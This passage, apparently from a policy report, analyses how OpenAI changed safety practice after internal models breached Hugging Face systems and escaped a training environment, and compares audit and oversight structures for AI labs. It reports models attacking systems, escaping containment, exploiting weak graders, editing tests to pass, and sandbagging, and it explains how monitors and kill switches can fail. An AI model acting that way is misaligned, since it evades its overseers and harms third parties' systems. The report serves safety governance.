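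The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on mandates. It observes that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing their models, so any sensible developer might move its safeguards earlier too. Anthropic's experience supports this explanation. After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic found that its own models had also breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The two companies have different rules and decision-makers, so OpenAI's particular mandate can't be the whole cause.

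The companies responded differently. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic believes its safeguards prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Both were slowing some releases or giving selected partners early access, but neither was stopping development. Competition may therefore have limited how long either was willing to wait.

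Not all commercial interests favoured a fast, open release. At first, only a small group of testers was to get Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so a product for selected defenders could serve both safety and sales. The sales motive wouldn't explain why OpenAI paused training runs, which delayed future products. The law is also a weak explanation for those pauses, because little of OpenAI's framework for regulators deals with internal models.

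TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that another internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September, after the August changes, and that the kill switch failed. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October.

### Where the new measures act

After the two escapes, OpenAI changed how it trains, monitors and stops its models, and where it runs them. Some changes began in August, and others followed the September pause.

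| Stage | Main changes | Type of intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Training objectives | Rewards that better discourage unsafe behaviour, training in honesty, and fewer opportunities to profit from weak graders or tools | Upstream |
| Containment | Stronger isolation, training without a live internet connection, and repeated simulated attacks on the barriers | Downstream |
| Monitoring | Automated checks of models' reasoning and actions during training and tests as well as in use | Downstream |
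| Response | Urgent alerts, a deadline for deciding whether to pause, and a faster way to stop a run | Downstream |

Most of these measures now act earlier than before, but only the changes to training objectives are upstream, in that they are meant to make the model less likely to attack. OpenAI moved barriers and monitors from the product into the laboratory, which would probably have helped in July, but containment leaves the hazard in place.

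The table doesn't show how much effort went into each stage. One change to the rewards could matter more than dozens of barriers. OpenAI estimated how much computing time the monitoring uses but gave no comparable figure for its alignment work, so outsiders can't tell whether it shifted resources towards prevention.

Some evidence suggests that the training changes worked. OpenAI built tests that gave models hard or impossible tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards customers get, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. In tests designed to trick models into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol.

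Both results come from OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI designed the cheating tests around the July incident, so a perfect score shows that Astra avoids a known kind of misbehaviour. The score is weaker evidence of how Astra would act in a situation nobody has anticipated. OpenAI lists "sandbagging", in which a model behaves differently in tests than in real use, among the problems it is still researching. It also kept the monitoring in place for Astra, which suggests that it doesn't rely on training alone.

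Containment has improved too, although the September escape came after the first round of changes. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes offline training environments and how the company uses its strongest models to attack the barriers. Those attacks still found weaknesses, including new ways to reach the internet. Staff can repair these weaknesses before another model exploits them, but testers will need to keep looking for new ones as models improve.

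The new response rules shift the burden of proof from stopping work to continuing it. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Columbia's engineers, by contrast, had to prove that there was a danger. Pausing by default requires less courage from safety staff because they can stop a run while they are still unsure.

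Responses should also become faster. In July, agents were attacking Hugging Face for more than a week before a security alert led OpenAI to them. Under the August rules, staff should receive an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting worrying behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and release, and rules for incidents. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes two of the research safeguards. A training job stops automatically if the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

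These times matter only if the monitors detect the problem and the people on call follow the rule. The research team helps decide whether an alert is false, and a pause may delay its work. It would be useful to know how often the teams have paused a run at the 30-minute deadline, and how often they have instead dismissed an alert that later proved real.

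## Rules and proposals for placing safety functions at AI labs

Under OpenAI's new response rules, staff should pause a run unless they can quickly explain an alarm. The person who gives that order may work for the people whose run it stops. Several recent rules and proposals address who should have this kind of power and whom they should answer to. OpenAI wants several senior leaders to have it, some researchers favour auditors who report to the board or come from outside the company, and governments have mostly left the choice to the companies.

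### Vetoes for senior leaders

Safety cases have usually been arguments for deploying a system, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define them, but the guidelines that OpenAI proposed in September 2026 apply them to training. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how OpenAI would have people approve one:

1. Staff write the safety case. It covers how training discourages bad behaviour, how the company contains the model, and how it monitors it.
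2. Another employee writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of research or a research vice president, the head of safety, and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
4. If someone later finds a problem that could undermine the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI should have a plan ready for pausing every run it affects.

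OpenAI's recommendations for frontier AI training say that the leaders in charge of a training run should also be responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and that this should count in their performance reviews. According to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), OpenAI had started to put the recommendations into practice and expected to adjust them.

The veto gives the head of safety a power that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks. But Saachi Jain, whom OpenAI called its head of safety in August, works two levels below the chief research officer, so her veto might stop work that her own managers wanted. In the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, the people who can refuse to relax a requirement don't control the schedule. At OpenAI, the other two people with a veto come from research. One refusal is enough to stop a run, so their vetoes can't make approval easier, but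 each of the three might assume that another had read the case closely.

The dissent report may be the best part of the design. Experiments by Moore and colleagues suggest that an employee whose job is to find flaws in a safety case will be biased towards finding them, which could offset the training team's opposite bias. Naval Reactors similarly asks for minority opinions. Without enough time and computing power to test the team's claims, though, the dissenter might only raise questions that the team could easily answer on paper.

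The rule on performance reviews resembles the requirement for an accountable executive in American aviation. A research leader who answers for safety has a reason to let staff spend a week repairing a faulty reward. The effect depends on what reviewers count. Counting incidents may make leaders reluctant to classify events as incidents, while counting completed safety cases may produce the "paper safety" that Haddon-Cave described.

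Under these guidelines, safety work also starts earlier than in most of the hospital and aviation arrangements. According to 卜, the safety case should cover checks on training data, repairs to environments that reward cheating, and whether the model has learned to recognise tests and adjust its behaviour. IT之家 reports that OpenAI also wants to be able to trace where a misaligned model's outputs went, because staff may have used them to train or grade other models. A hospital has to do similar tracing when it recalls a contaminated batch of medicine.

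### Internal audit and the board

Large companies often divide responsibility for risk into three "lines of defence". The people who make and sell the product manage its risks day to day. Specialists in risk or compliance set limits for them and monitor whether they comply. Internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs, and report to the board. At an AI lab, the first line would be the researchers who train a model, and the second might be the team that tests it for dangerous abilities.

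In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), Gomez, Buick and colleagues write that Jonas Schuett was among the first to argue, in 2024, that AI labs should have internal auditors. He thought auditors could examine risks in the organisation that tests of a model would miss. But he also thought that audits could slow releases, that auditors would need rare technical skills, and that keeping them independent would be hard in a fast-moving company run by its founder.

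In Gomez and colleagues' more detailed design, a chief audit executive identifies the company's biggest risks and proposes an audit plan, which the board approves. The auditors could work at three levels, and Gomez and colleagues assess the costs of each.

| What the auditors examine | Example | How quickly the findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Whether tests of dangerous abilities reflect its real behaviour | Quickly | High | High |
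| The systems around it | Whether logs and monitors would catch an intruder | At a medium rate | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Whether people can raise concerns, and who can override a release decision | Slowly | Low | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements. If they are right, a company that wants to show it has an audit function will be tempted to start by auditing governance, which is cheapest and delays nothing. The Nimrod's auditors checked only the process. To avoid doing the same, a lab's auditors should also re-test a few of the claims the board has received about models.

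A lab could hire its own auditors, outsource the work, or employ a chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. The last option seems best suited to AI because few people can assess a frontier model and most labs couldn't employ enough of them full time. Gomez and colleagues think this arrangement also makes it easier to give auditors different levels of access. For example, an outside specialist could inspect the most sensitive material in a secure room for a limited time.

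How often to audit is harder to settle. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so an auditor who came once a year would miss two or three releases between visits. More frequent audits would take up more of the safety teams' time, as Anthropic's experience with testing every three months suggests.

The evidence that internal auditors speak more freely to a board is mixed. A better reason for having them report to the board is that it can act on their findings. Even so, internal auditors mostly test whether existing controls work. They could discover that nobody checks training environments for flawed scoring, but researchers would still have to fix the scoring.

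### Auditors from outside the company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent organisations use confidential information to verify labs' claims about safety and security. The auditors would look at the whole company, including how it uses models internally and how it makes safety decisions. Miles Brundage, the lead author, used to run OpenAI's AGI Readiness team.

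Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more confidential material, rely less on the company's word and examine risks across the company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The third and fourth aren't feasible yet. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

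Auditors would also state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse if those assumptions stopped being true. NASA could have applied such a rule to the shuttle's old waivers.

The Gujarat trial is the best test of a scheme like this, and the proposal includes some of what worked there. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, and standard contracts to prevent companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. A central fund paid Gujarat's auditors, but Brundage and colleagues only call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Until someone finds one, an auditor's next contract may depend on the company it has just criticised.

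OpenAI has begun a smaller experiment. After Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators with employee-level access, Sam Altman promised on 12 September 2026 that OpenAI would do the same, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Two months later, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | Subject | A notable condition |
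|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their safeguards, and whether anyone would notice | It needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or its own evidence, to publish what employees say |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | It sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
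| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | It can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

Transluce's terms show that these arrangements can make an assessor only partly independent of the lab. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit says it is taking no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Its staff can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, which will also receive the full report. However, OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, though Transluce can disclose publicly which requests were refused. Transluce also hopes to do a larger assessment in early 2027, which could make it reluctant to damage its relationship with OpenAI now.

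The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious restriction, because a model built only for internal research did most of the damage at Hugging Face. If Transluce found a similar problem, the board committee would learn about it but the public wouldn't, which makes the committee's willingness to act more important.

Critics think OpenAI gives its embedded safety assessors too little access. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research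 saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Boeing's history supports the critics' argument about internal messages. An assessor who sees only test results and approved documents could miss a warning like the one a Boeing employee raised internally about the 737 MAX's flight-control software.

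Assessors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. One had co-led its safety cases programme, and another was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they told OpenAI's oversight bodies that they had acted within its rules and that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is their side of a dispute, and they may be wrong about why OpenAI dismissed them. But whatever the reason, employees who are unsure what they may tell an outsider will probably say less. The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would also help assessors.

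### What governments ask for

The European code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a rule about internal audit. According to Gomez and colleagues, a company that signs it must decide who is responsible for checking whether its management of systemic risks is adequate, and the results must go to the board or an equivalent body. The company can choose whether employees or outsiders do this and how to organise them. The checker could therefore work for the head of research, as long as the findings reach the board.

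California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) doesn't seem to have done much to constrain who OpenAI's safety teams report to. Two months after OpenAI published its framework for complying with the law, it moved those teams under a research leader. At least as OpenAI applies the law, a company can comply whether or not its safety teams report to a research leader.

OpenAI also has obligations that other labs don't. Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that state attorneys general obtained commitments from the company on the kinds of decisions that led to the Hugging Face break-in, such as how to supervise an unreleased model and when to resume testing. If this campaign group's interpretation is correct, the officials could ask who made those decisions and whether the board's safety committee had a chance to intervene.

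The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has the most to say about reporting lines. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers:

1. Controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
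3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board hears from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers, and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The accord is close to the three lines of defence, with an outside party added. It would give checkers a route to the board at every company that signed, and its controls would apply from training onwards. But the accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

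On 3 December, the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for the technical controls by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. The agreement sets no date for the auditors to finish their work.

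The companies can meet the December deadlines by making appointments, but a new post may come without authority, as it did at NASA after Challenger. The published terms don't specify who can dismiss the internal team's leader, who sets the team's budget or whether the team can stop a run.

Even the team's job is unclear. Under the accord, it checks other people's controls, but in the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the team and the auditor "monitor model safety". A company could take this to mean the team that already monitors its models. That team would then assess its own monitoring, the kind of self-review de Zwaan and colleagues studied.

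### How labs differ from hospitals and airlines

Most of the evidence for and against these designs comes from other industries. AI labs differ from those industries in at least four ways that affect the choice between independent and embedded safety teams.

SENIC could compare infection rates at hundreds of hospitals, but AI labs have few comparable accidents to count, so a lab that reorganises its safety staff may never learn whether this helped. Suppose a lab averages four serious incidents a year (an invented figure) and has only two in the year after a reorganisation. If incidents occur independently and the reorganisation changed nothing, the lab would still have two or fewer in a year about 24% of the time. Managers therefore have to rely on safety staff's judgement, and this is where a checker who isn't independent can do the most harm unnoticed. This strengthens the case for independence,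 and especially for having someone else re-test a sample of the findings. It also means that nobody can yet show from labs' own records which structure is safer.

Hazards can arise during training, before there is a product to inspect. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier. Models can also recognise when they are being tested, so passing a final test is less reassuring for a model than for an aircraft wing. Both points favour embedding evaluators, though Apollo would gain if the practice spread. They are stronger arguments against late testing than against independence, because an evaluator who reports to a separate manager can still monitor a training run.

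Many safety staff also do core research. Unlike a hospital's safety officer, who doesn't usually perform surgery, an alignment researcher may design the rewards that make a model both safer and more useful. Moving all such researchers into a separate unit would remove some of the people best able to prevent safety problems from model development, which favours embedding them there for design work. Their dual role also makes it more important that someone independent makes the final judgement, since researchers may find it hard to see faults in a method they invented.

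AI designs change within months, so an auditor who leaves a lab for a year may return to unfamiliar training methods, whereas an engineer who knows one airliner can use that knowledge for decades. This strengthens the case for embedding auditors in research teams, or at least having them work there regularly. But developers can retrain or patch a model more easily than Boeing can replace a wing, so a late reviewer has a better chance of getting a change made. Early access is therefore somewhat less essential than in aviation, except for hazards that can do harm during training.

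### A two-part arrangement

Since each approach has advantages, a lab might try to combine the two. For example, a lab that trains models in 500 simulated environments could place 20 safety engineers in the teams that build them. A head of safety outside the research organisation would decide the engineers' pay and promotions. A separate assurance unit of eight people would report to a board committee, have its own computing budget and be able to halt a training run. Former members of training teams would have to wait two years before joining the unit.

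In an ordinary week, an engineer notices that a model can pass a programming task by editing the test, and fixes the scoring that afternoon. Meanwhile, the assurance unit picks 50 of the 500 environments at random and tries to cheat in each. If ten of the 500 still reward cheating, the unit has about a 65% chance of finding at least one. If only one does, the chance is 10%. Random checks are therefore a good way to find out whether the engineers are careless, but they will probably miss a single dangerous fault. To find one, the unit needs engineers to tell it which environments worry them.

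This dependence could make the arrangement start to fail. To save time, the unit might let engineers choose which environments it checks. An engineer who hopes to move into research could leave out environments that a future boss is proud of, even though that boss doesn't decide the engineer's pay today. NASA had a similar weakness when its independent warrant holders relied on "trusted agents" who worked on the projects. The unit should keep choosing its sample at random and treat the engineers' suggestions as additions to it.

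Both groups could also miss some risks. Suppose researchers use one model's answers to train the next. The engineers examine environments and the unit examines runs, so each might assume the other was checking the answers. The board committee could make one named person responsible for anything that passes between models.

A serious incident would strain the arrangement further. All eight members of the unit might spend two months investigating it, and the random checks would stop. Nothing would seem wrong at first, because without checks the unit would find no faults. Repenning and Sterman would expect the checks to stay low even after the investigation ended. The lab could prevent this by reserving two people for checks and hiring outside help for investigations.

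The unit could also become reluctant to halt runs. If it halts one over a false alarm, the lab may lose a week of expensive computing time. Even if nobody punishes the unit, its leader may start asking the research director's opinion before halting anything, and after a year or so the unit would be seeking permission. The committee could make this less likely by judging the decision on the evidence the unit had at the time, and by backing a reasonable halt even when the alarm was false.
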